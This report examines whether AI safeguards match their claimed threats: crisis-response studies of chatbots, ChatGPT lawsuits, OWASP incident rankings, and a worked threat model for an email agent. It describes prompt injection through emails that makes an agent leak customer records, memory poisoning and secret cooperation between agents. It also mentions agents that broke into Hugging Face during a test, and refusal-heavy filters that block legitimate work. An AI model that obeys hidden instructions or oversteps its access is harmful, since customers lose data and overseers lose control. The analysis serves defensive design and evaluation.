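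The courts have so far dealt mostly with procedure. In February 2026, a judge combined the case with 11 others against OpenAI, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. That ruling, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), does not decide whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. By August, the cases had been assigned to Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit about a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

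Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits by several families over teenagers' suicides. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI.

### OpenAI's figures

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite more than 700 million weekly users for that August, and 0.15% of that would be about a million people a week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that these conversations are hard to detect and that the estimate may change a lot.

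The same announcement reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers about mental health, so the scores depend partly on which clinicians are judging.

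OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations, using a new set of cases chosen because models were likely to fail them. This responds directly to the weakness it had admitted in August. But the published comparison covers conversations in which the user asks for self-harm instructions, so it tests whether the model keeps refusing over a long conversation. That is easier than noticing a crisis the user hasn't mentioned.

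Part of the reported improvement is also uncertain. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the score for conversations expressing suicidal intent rose from 87.4% to 93.3% with the update. When OpenAI published results for GPT-5.1, the same two versions of GPT-5 both scored 89.3%. The improvement on requests for instructions was 8.5 percentage points in both sets of results.

OpenAI's tests have since become more demanding. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 mostly on very long conversations that already contained bad answers from earlier models, and it added simulated users for GPT-5.4.

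In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry signs of serious danger from one conversation to the next. They address cases in which someone mentions suicide one evening and asks an apparently harmless question the next day. Tests of single conversations can't reveal failures in such cases. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

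### The same signs, all at once or one at a time

Early independent studies mostly tested chatbots with single questions. In one study, described in Fortune (2025), McBain and colleagues worked with psychiatrists and psychologists to write 30 questions about suicide, ranked by risk, and then put them to three chatbots. The chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest questions, but their answers varied on high-risk questions that were slightly less direct.

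Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested assistants on indirect signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They wrote an ordinary conversation of 21 user messages about things like dinner and replying to a friend. With three mental health support workers, they also wrote sets of five passing remarks that suggested one of these problems, each in a mild, medium and strong version. No single remark was meant to amount to a crisis, but together they were worrying. The researchers compared conversations in which the user made all five remarks in the last message with conversations in which the user made one remark in every fifth message.

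Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond in each case, from gently suggesting support to dealing with the danger before the task. Peart and colleagues ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models and graded the final reply:

| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | At least suggested support, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
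| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |

The 3% for GPT-5.5 overstates the problem, because the model still suggested some kind of support in 71% of those conversations. Two support workers at one London service set the standard, which was strict. But they expected almost the same response either way, so their strictness can't explain the gap between the first two columns.

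The grading may explain some of the gap. A chatbot that recommended a doctor after the third remark but didn't repeat the advice after the fifth would count as failing. When *DistressBench* gave credit for anything a model had done earlier in a conversation, the model met an additional 13.5% of the criteria. That change would probably narrow the gap for GPT-5.5 but is unlikely to close it.

Peart and colleagues tested the models through the API, without the instructions, extra classifiers and memory that a consumer app may add. ChatGPT's safety summaries might have helped, but OpenAI designed them for acute danger such as suicide, not for a user who mentions poor sleep and a missed meal.

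A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues, which Peart and colleagues summarize, found a similar pattern. Three assistants responded appropriately to signs of suicide risk in 87.5% of cases when the messages arrived in one prompt and in 50% when they arrived over five turns. The single prompt also included an instruction to consider everything the user had said, which may explain part of the difference.

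Companies present these safeguards as protection against a user's crisis going unnoticed or getting worse. In four of these six models, the safeguard mainly addresses crises that users describe in a single message. It targets the intended users and harm, but it is poorly matched to how crises come up, because people often reveal distress gradually while asking for something else.

### After the first referral

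A user may still refuse help after making an explicit statement and receiving a correct referral. To study what chatbots do next, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026 for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

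The chatbots recommended help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, so a test of only the first reply would have found almost no difference between them. The average number of times a user refused help before the chatbot stopped recommending it ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five pairs of consecutive versions compared, the newer version stopped after fewer refusals.

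A chatbot that stops repeating a referral sooner isn't necessarily worse. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating it, but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. Suicide prevention courses teach people to find out what is stopping someone from getting help, but almost no chatbot did this. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 2% asked about it. Nobody has yet tested which of these approaches leads more people to seek help.

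The Raines' lawyers argue that ChatGPT should have ended such conversations. They object to a change in May 2024, when OpenAI replaced outright refusal with an instruction to give users space "to feel heard and understood." Ending a conversation would prevent the chatbot from giving dangerous answers later in it, but could also leave someone alone in a crisis. A test that counts only forbidden answers would favor a chatbot that always ends the conversation.

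### What the law requires

New York has required companion chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts since November 2025. Since January 2026, California has required developers of these chatbots to have a protocol for such cases, including referral to crisis services. Peart and colleagues point out that both laws apply only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so they don't cover indirect signs. According to Nepal and colleagues, the laws also don't specify what a chatbot should do after a refusal.

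Neither law requires companies to test chatbots in long conversations. A company could probably satisfy the referral rule with a chatbot that gives a hotline number once and does nothing more. The procedural rulings in the ChatGPT cases don't require such tests either, though the Raines have asked the court to order OpenAI to add safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. For now, companies that test long conversations do so voluntarily and design the tests themselves.

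### Help, privacy and false alarms

Hotline messages may well save some lives. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide call it. But a message is easy to show, and even a small share of a million people a week is a large number. In a British survey that Peart and colleagues cite, 20% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Those are users' own judgments, so they don't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

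Stronger measures conflict with privacy. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might report threats to others to the police but was not reporting self-harm, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. This privacy may itself help protect users. In an experiment that Peart and colleagues describe, people who believed a computer was interviewing them were less afraid of revealing personal matters than those who thought a person was involved. If users expected ChatGPT to alert someone, some would stop telling it how they felt, and it would have even fewer signs to recognize.

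As with the search for criminals among a provider's users, most alarms would be false because the signs are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so more than 95% of alarms would be false if the detector had the error rates assumed in that example. If each alarm only makes the model ask how the user is doing, most people won't mind. Calling the police or a parent each time would be much harder to justify.

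Better use of context could reduce false alarms. In OpenAI's own tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without safety summaries. This suggests a chatbot can keep track of serious warning signs without making its ordinary answers noticeably worse.

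## How often safeguards miss the claimed threat

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how often AI safeguards miss their claimed threats. The closest studies are reviews of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 143 of the safety benchmarks it covered, or 68%, rely on single exchanges with a model. Such a test can't detect a chatbot that overlooks distress spread over a long conversation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a broader review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

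These figures concern the quality of tests. A badly tested safeguard may still address the right threat, and a company can cite a good benchmark for a claim that the benchmark doesn't support.

Phishing training, SOC 2 reports and the five AI safeguards don't show how often safeguards miss the claimed threat either, because several of these cases became known through a lawsuit, a leak or exposed logs. Even if 950 of 1,000 safeguards fitted their threats, a writer looking for bad examples would still have 50 to choose from. Even a random sample of seven would give only a rough estimate. If six of the seven were mismatched, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 42% to nearly 100%.

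### The seven cases compared

Phishing training and password expiry belong to the same case but have separate rows here because their results differ.

| Safeguard | Claimed threat | Addressed threat | Tested threat | Form of mismatch | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing training | An outsider who tricks employees by email | The same | Fake phishing emails | None, but the effect is small | Strong: a randomized trial with 19,789 employees |
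| Password expiry | An outsider who knows a password, or intruders in general | An outsider who returns after the change and can't guess the new password | Guessing the new password from the old one | Harm, if the claim includes quick thefts | Moderate: real passwords from one university |
| SOC 2 report | Often just "insecurity" | Intruders and dishonest staff who use the seller's own systems | None: auditors check controls without simulating attacks | Route, if the buyer fears hidden instructions | Moderate: it rests on what the criteria require |
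| Refusals in coding models | Criminals who use the model | Criminals whose requests reveal their purpose | Openly harmful requests and jailbreaks | Actor | Moderate: real logs, but no failure rate |
| Weapons filters | Novices who need many answers, and more recently states | Novices who use a filtered version of the model | Known jailbreaks, volunteers and bug bounties | Little for novices, actor for states | Moderate on blocking, weak on weapons prevented |
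| Prompt-injection filters | An outsider who hides instructions in content | Offensive text, users' jailbreaks or hidden instructions, depending on the filter | Mostly fixed sets of known attacks | Harm, or actor and route; none for document detectors | Strong on what the filters inspect, weak on losses prevented |
| Approval prompts | Any harmful action by an agent | Harmful actions that the user sees and recognizes | An obviously dangerous command | Route | Fairly strong: an experiment with 1,053 testers and 290 public reports |
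| Crisis responses | A crisis that goes unnoticed or gets worse | Mainly crises described in one message | Forbidden requests and, more recently, long conversations | Route | Moderate: simulated conversations without a consumer app's extra protections |

Each of the AI safeguards reacts to what is visible to a filter, a model or a person at one moment, such as a request or a command, but the danger often depends on something that isn't visible then. A coding model can't verify who owns the server it is attacking, and a programmer approving the transfer of report.csv can't see what the agent copied into it an hour earlier. Weapons filters partly avoid this problem by blocking whole topics.

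The tests also tend to simulate the part of the threat that is easiest to write down, such as an openly harmful request that fits on one line. A realistic test of a slowly developing crisis requires 21 messages and the judgment of mental health workers.

The cases differ most in how much the result depends on the wording of the claim. For the same filter, a researcher could record a match based on Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, or a mismatch based on its broader claim to limit what malicious actors can do.

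### What developers disclose

For most AI products, there is no public record of which threats the safeguards were tested against. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no public information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a system card about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Of the 240 entries on safety (eight for each agent), 135 were empty.

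An empty entry means the researchers found nothing public, so a developer may have run tests and kept the results private. The developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments. Some companies were willing to publish test results on how well their products work, and nine agents had public capability scores.

Testing a model is a poor substitute for testing the agent that uses it. A model that refuses to write a threatening email may still forward invoices to a stranger once it has access to a mailbox. Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent's safety depends on its planning, tools and memory as well as on the model.

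Published tests don't settle how safeguards perform in use, either. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found "important evidence gaps" about the real-world effectiveness of technical safeguards. They attribute the gaps partly to companies developing and releasing models so quickly that little time is left to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect data systematically.

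### What OWASP counted

The nearest thing to field data is the collection of incidents behind the 2026 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) explain how they built the collection. They lead the OWASP list but present the analysis as their own work, not an official OWASP document.

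They collected 7,714 records from four public databases and classified 6,639 of them. Of those, 6,297 came from CVE, GHSA and OSV, which list software security flaws, and 342 came from AIAAIC, which collects news about harm involving AI. Three language models assigned each record to one of 20 candidate risks or to none. More than a third of the records (2,394) fit none of the risks, including cases of biased hiring tools and mistaken facial recognition. A statistical model then corrected the counts for classification errors, using samples checked by a person.

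The published list combines the incident-based ranking, weighted at 25%, with a survey of practitioners, weighted at 75%. The OWASP GenAI Security Project credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the list, but only about 29 people answered the survey.

The two rankings barely agree. Lambros and Wilson measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce. It was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Five risks account for the widest disagreements:

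| Risk | Rank by experts (90% interval) | Rank by incidents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Poisoning of an agent's long-term memory | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks through the interface that connects agents to tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Use of a language model as a weapon | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Incident counts alone would have placed prompt injection outside the top ten, but its uncertainty interval is so wide that the data are also compatible with fourth place.

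Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust because sorting the incident records with other, stronger language models would not have changed the order. That is reassuring about the sorting, but the other models sorted records from the same collection, so the check doesn't test whether those records are a fair sample of what goes wrong. The survey also carried three quarters of the weight, so the incidents had little chance of overturning the experts' first choice.

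### Why prompt injection has so few incidents

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low number of recorded incidents: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database."

There is little evidence that defenses are this strong. Bengio and colleagues cite developers' own figures showing that attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time, although the rate had been falling. Staufer and colleagues found documented defenses against prompt injection for only seven of the 30 agents they studied. Companies may have defenses they don't describe, and an injection that succeeds against a model with few permissions may do nothing worth reporting. So OWASP could still be right, but its explanation would fit almost any low count.

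Reporting bias could produce the same result. Databases of software flaws mostly cover widely used products. If a company's in-house email assistant sends its invoices to a stranger, there may be no widely used product to list, and the company may never notice the theft or may have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Collections of news and public submissions have a similar gap. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) linked 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database to 47 AI vendors, but that database depends on journalists, users and researchers to submit cases.

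The sorting may also undercount prompt injections, because each record gets only one label. The invoice theft could be labeled prompt injection for its route, disclosure of sensitive information for its harm, or excessive agency for the permissions that made it possible. Whichever label the models choose, the case is not counted under the other two. Lambros and Wilson describe this confusion between prompt injection and the exposure of a system's hidden instructions, since attackers often do one to achieve the other.

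Finally, the experts may have the wrong priorities. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that practitioners can be swayed by what they have read recently and by the previous year's list, where prompt injection also ranked first.

The number of public reports can't separate these explanations because it is the product of three unknown quantities: the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the share of successes that somebody reports. With invented figures, three very different situations produce the same count:

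| Explanation | Attempts | Successes | Share reported | Public reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defenses | 100,000 | 100 (0.1%) | 50% | 50 |
| Reporting bias | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 5% | 50 |
| Wrong priorities | 500 | 100 (20%) | 50% | 50 |

Researchers would therefore have to measure each quantity separately. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studies attempts on public websites, including how common hidden instructions are, what they are meant to achieve and how well they work. For email, a research group could set up decoy assistants with fake invoices and no defenses. If strong defenses explain the low count, attackers should steal invoices from the decoys far more often than from protected assistants that receive the same messages. If hardly anyone attacks the decoys, the experts have probably overestimated how common the attack is.

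Researchers could estimate the share of successful attacks that become public by asking companies or their insurers for confidential figures and checking how many of those cases appear in the databases. They would also need to know the losses, because even with an accurate count, a rare attack that empties a company's mailboxes could deserve first place on the list.

For now, reporting bias and the single label seem at least as likely as strong defenses to explain most of the gap. Staufer and colleagues offer some support for this. They looked only at leading agents and found that eight of the 30 had known security incidents or concerns. These were related to prompt injection and concentrated in browser agents.

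### Attackers in research and in practice

Researchers had compared threat models with practice before agents became common. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They asked what an outsider could see or change in the respondents' systems. They then compared the answers with what academic papers assumed about six kinds of attack, including poisoning (tampering with the training data) and model stealing (copying a model by sending it many queries).

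All six attacks were possible against some of the systems, but the papers often assumed the attacker had too much access. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker changed 10% to 30% of the training data. By a rough estimate, fewer than 11% of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. Some attacks on a finished model require the attacker to submit inputs and access the model's internal numbers, and only 4.1% of respondents allowed outsiders to do both.

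For model stealing, comparing typical query counts overstates the mismatch. Most of the papers needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, while companies tended to allow either very few or an unlimited number. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system with no limit. About 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, so the attack was practical against their systems.

Grosse and colleagues recruited people through social media and professional groups, and a quarter of the participants skipped at least one question about access. The survey also excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT, so it is more useful as history than as a guide to today's assistants. Someone with only an email address can attack an email assistant without access to its training data or model weights.

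Newer research may have neglected a different group of threats. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorted papers by the part of an agent that an attack targets and how long the attack takes to unfold. The attacks it rates as most severe, which include slow corruption of an agent's memory and secret cooperation between agents, made up only 6.3% of the 144 entries. These ratings are judgments, and too few such attacks have been reported so far to check the ratings against losses.

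### A study that could estimate the rate

To estimate how often safeguards are mismatched, researchers would first need a sampling frame, a list of all safeguard claims that they could sample at random. They could define a claim as a statement on a public page that a named safeguard prevents or reduces a particular danger. Public pages would include product pages, system cards and technical documentation. A list that began with lawsuits or news stories would have the same bias as the seven cases.

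The AI Agent Index shows how to choose the products. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept the 30 that met written criteria for autonomy, importance and public availability. They also archived the web pages they used. A study of safeguards would also need to cover chatbots and separately sold filters. It would need to archive every page on the same date, because companies rewrite their claims. The researchers would then draw 100 claims at random.

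Two coders would work through the sample independently. For each safeguard, they would first read the technical documentation and record the actor, route and harm that the mechanism can affect. They would then read the claim and record the same three things for the claimed threat. This order keeps the sales language from influencing their view of the mechanism. The reviewer who checked OWASP's records similarly labeled each incident before seeing the language models' answers.

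OWASP categories are too broad to use for coding threats. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* compared five documented attacks and found that some with the same OWASP label needed entirely different defenses. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of four agent benchmarks, recommends that claims also specify the target, the model version and the population they cover.

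The coders should also record which threat was tested and whether the test included any harmless cases. The same audit found that a rule that labeled everything "unsafe" outscored five of the models on one benchmark. A company could quote such a score for a filter that blocks all of its customers' work.

Some claims will be too vague to code as matched or mismatched. "Enterprise-grade protection", for example, doesn't specify an actor, route or harm, so a coder would have to guess what the company meant. These claims need their own category, and claims about safeguards whose mechanism is secret need a separate one.

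Suppose the coders examine 100 claims and find 40 mismatches, 35 matches and 25 claims that are too vague. The estimated share of mismatches among all claims is 40%, with a standard error of the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, or roughly 30% to 50%. Among the 75 clear claims, the share is 53%, with an interval of about 42% to 65%. The researchers should report both figures, because a company could otherwise argue about which one is the real rate. To halve the width of an interval, they would need four times as many claims.

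Before trusting these numbers, they would check how well the two coders agree. Suppose the coders give the same answer for 80 of the 100 claims, and each uses the three categories in the proportions above. By chance, they would agree on 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 34.5%, of claims. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which is (0.80 − 0.345) / (1 − 0.345), or about 0.69. That would be respectable for a judgment this difficult. A kappa near the 0.20 found between OWASP's experts and incidents would mean the definitions needed rewriting before a recount.

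Having a second person check the first person's answers is easier but less informative. In the AI Agent Index, reviewers and annotators disagreed on only 37 of 1,350 entries, but most of the entries were matters of fact, such as a release date, and people who check an existing answer tend to accept it.

The interval also assumes the claims are independent, but a company often repeats the same sentence for several products. If the 100 claims came from 20 companies with five each, and claims from the same company had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 45 independent claims, and the interval would widen to 26% to 54%. Sampling only one claim from each company would avoid this problem, if there were enough companies.

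The mismatch rate is a share of claims, so a rate of 40% would not mean that 40% of users were in danger. A mismatch matters more in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users than in a product with 50 customers, so the researchers might also weight each claim by the number of people who rely on it. If they repeated the study every year, companies could lower their mismatch rate by making their claims vaguer. A fall in the rate would be a sign of improvement only if the share of claims too vague to code had not risen.

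## Building a threat model for an email agent

A company that wants to use language models on customer email can choose among several threat modeling methods designed for AI. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests three of them on a real system that turns customers' emails into market reports. The system has ten processes (three of which use language models), seven data stores, 27 data flows and two outside parties. Plain STRIDE, Microsoft's method with six threat categories, would require 166 checks for a diagram of that size (10 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 27 × 3 + 2 × 2), and none of the six categories mentions prompts or models.

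The researchers examined only the parts of the system that involve AI and the data flowing in and out of them. One method, the AI-as-a-Service framework, lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets such as data and models. Another, ADMIn, starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that adds assets such as prompts to the drawing and draws on catalogs like MITRE's ATLAS. The researchers compared the results with the 2025 edition of OWASP's top ten list:

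| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
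| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The tenth category, which concerns the databases some models search, didn't apply to this system. Even the two better methods covered only four of the nine relevant categories.

Missing prompt injection is a serious failure when the system reads strangers' emails. The AI-as-a-Service framework does include "evasion", in which someone manipulates an input to change a model's behavior. A more generous reader might give it partial credit for this, but the researchers counted only clear matches. The gaps in supply chain and excessive agency are harder to excuse, since the company rents its models from Microsoft and lets them handle customer data. Age may partly explain the omissions, since none of the eight methods the researchers considered was newer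 than 2024, and methods for agents became common only later.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the three methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI on every question, and all three methods scored lowest on finding threats that arise from how people use the system. One member said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. To adopt such a method, the team wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to their existing ticket system. These are first impressions, because the team had only read a report about the methods, not applied them. The study also covers a single system, and a system whose models could issue refunds might have revealed different gaps.

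### What analysts overlook

People who apply plain STRIDE also miss many threats. For *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 computer science master's students analyze a newspaper publishing system in teams of about four. Experts worked out which threats in Microsoft's catalog applied to the system and checked the teams' reports against them.

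About four in five of the threats the teams reported were correct. But the teams missed 64% of the applicable threats in the first two years of the study, and 69% in the third, when the system included logins and access controls. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent more time didn't find more threats. Students who had missed most of the threats still rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty.

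The participants were students working without software tools, and the experts counted trivial and grave omissions equally. Professionals might do better. But omissions were counted against a catalog, so a threat absent from the catalog could not count as missed.

Threat modeling tools can also be tested on software with known flaws. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) gave two tools diagrams of two deliberately vulnerable applications, then counted how many of the flaws the tools' threats described. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE from a fixed library, covered 39 of the 70 flaws. It missed all ten in the AI customer support feature of one application, a bank. ThreMoLIA, the researchers' own tool, uses a language model that consults STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP lists. At its best it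 covered 65 flaws, including those ten.

This count doesn't penalize irrelevant threats, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would get a perfect score. The language model may also have been trained on the applications, although the researchers renamed them. Microsoft's tool scored zero out of ten on AI support, which neither problem explains. Its library presumably contains few threats of that kind.

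### The agent and the outcomes to prevent

Suppose an online furniture shop gives an agent access to its customer service mailbox. The agent reads each message, looks up the customer and sends a reply. This agent is much simpler than the market report system, but unlike the assistant that helps an employee with an inbox, it answers strangers without an employee asking it to.

The shop wants to protect its customers' records, its reputation and its ability to answer mail. Its managers write down three outcomes they would not accept:

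- Someone receives another customer's record.
- The shop's address sends a customer a fraudulent link, false information or a promise that nobody authorized.
- Customers wait more than a working day for an answer.

Some evidence supports starting with outcomes. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until the end. The second group found more medium- and low-priority threats, and the two techniques were about equally productive overall.

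### Who could cause them

A stranger who knows the shop's email address can send the agent messages. A customer can do the same, but also knows how the shop words its messages, and may want an undeserved refund or a former partner's new address. An employee who can edit the agent's standing instructions could change how it treats everyone. The company that hosts the language model handles all the text the agent processes, so an intruder there might be able to read it.

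The agent belongs on this list too, because it can cause all three outcomes without an outside attacker. If two customers are called Anna Weber, it may send one of them the other's order. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test are a far more serious example.

The analyst can list the agent as an actor without a theory of its intentions, by asking what its permissions would allow if it did the wrong thing for any reason. This question changes which controls look useful. For example, a filter for hidden instructions can't prevent the mix-up between the two Anna Webers, because neither of their emails contains hidden instructions.

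The team should also write down its assumptions, since each one can remove threats from the analysis. For example, the shop assumes that the agent and staff logins are the only ways into the customer database. If that is wrong, an intruder could copy every record without emailing the agent.

### Where data crosses a boundary

The drawing shows two outside parties: the people who write to the shop and the staff who manage the agent. There are two processes, the language model and an ordinary program that fetches mail and carries out the model's requests. The data stores are the mailbox, the customer database and the standing instructions. Nine data flows connect all of these, and seven of them cross a trust boundary, in five places:

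| Crossing | What passes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondent to mailbox | Text from anyone | A forged sender, a hidden instruction or a flood of messages |
| Program to model and back | Mail and records go out, proposed actions come back | The host leaks data or changes the model, or the model proposes something harmful |
| Program to database and back | A query goes in, a record comes out | The program fetches the wrong record, fetches too much or changes a record |
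| Program to correspondent | The reply | It contains someone else's data, a harmful link or a false statement |
| Staff to standing instructions | New rules for the agent | A careless or malicious change |

Applying the STRIDE categories at each crossing brings up threats that are easy to forget, such as repudiation. A customer might deny having canceled an order, and the shop would need to know whether the customer wrote the request or the agent made it up.

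The analyst then adds the five categories that all three methods missed. The shop depends on a rented model and third-party software libraries, so it has a supply chain. Its program mails whatever the model writes, which is an output handling problem. The agent has excessive agency if its database account can change records when it only needs to read them. A leak of the standing instructions would be serious if they contained a password. The agent might also give misinformation, such as overstating to a parent how much weight a bunk bed can hold.

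### An attack tree with invented numbers

The worst threats cross more than one trust boundary. A stranger's hidden instruction arrives in an email, but the harm occurs when the agent sends its reply, so the team draws an attack tree for the outcome "someone receives another customer's record".

On the stranger's branch, an attack succeeds only if the instruction gets past a filter on incoming mail, the model obeys it, and the program sends the record. Suppose one stranger makes a serious attempt during the year, and the chances of these steps are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, each assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. These numbers are invented, like all the others in this tree. The chance that the attempt succeeds is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12.

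The other branch is a mix-up with no attacker, which the team gives a 0.10 chance of happening during the year. The team can afford one of two controls. A better filter would reduce the chance that an instruction gets through from 0.3 to 0.1. A recipient rule in the program would allow a customer's record to go only to the address stored in that record. This would reduce the chance that the program sends the record to the stranger from 0.8 to 0.05. The remaining 0.05 covers cases such as a stranger who has taken over the customer's mailbox.

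| Control | Attack by a stranger | Mix-up without an attacker | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.208 |
| Better filter | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.136 |
| Recipient rule | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0075 | 0.02 | 0.027 |
| Both | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.022 |

The last column assumes that the two branches are independent, so its value without either control is 1 − 0.88 × 0.90. The recipient rule is better against the stranger and also prevents most mix-ups, which the filter can't affect. Once the rule is in place, the better filter adds very little.

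This ranking is more reliable than the numbers behind it. When every step must succeed, a control that divides the chance of one step by some factor divides the attacker's overall chance by the same factor. The filter divides the stranger's chance by three and the rule divides it by 16, and they would still do so if the model obeyed 90% of hidden instructions instead of half. However, the ranking depends on the rule working as described. If staff made exceptions for customers writing from a new address often enough to leave the last step at 0.3, the stranger's chance would be 0.045, and the filter would be slightly better on that branch.

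Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, use CVSS, a standard system for scoring software flaws, to rate how easy each step is instead of assigning it a probability. The easiest step determines the score if an attacker can choose between several, and the hardest does if all of them are necessary.

They applied this to a healthcare assistant and listed five ways an attacker could control what reaches the model. Multi-factor authentication reduces the score for one of these, hijacking a user's account, from 2.84 to 1.23. But taking over a user's computer still scores 3.89, so authentication alone leaves the overall score unchanged. The shop is in a worse position because a stranger can send text to its model without hijacking anything.

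With scores, a team doesn't have to invent probabilities, but rating a series of necessary steps by the hardest one can hide progress. If the shop cut the chance of the program sending the record from 0.8 to 0.4, it would halve the stranger's chance of success. The hardest-step rating wouldn't change, because getting past the filter, at 0.3, would still be the hardest step.

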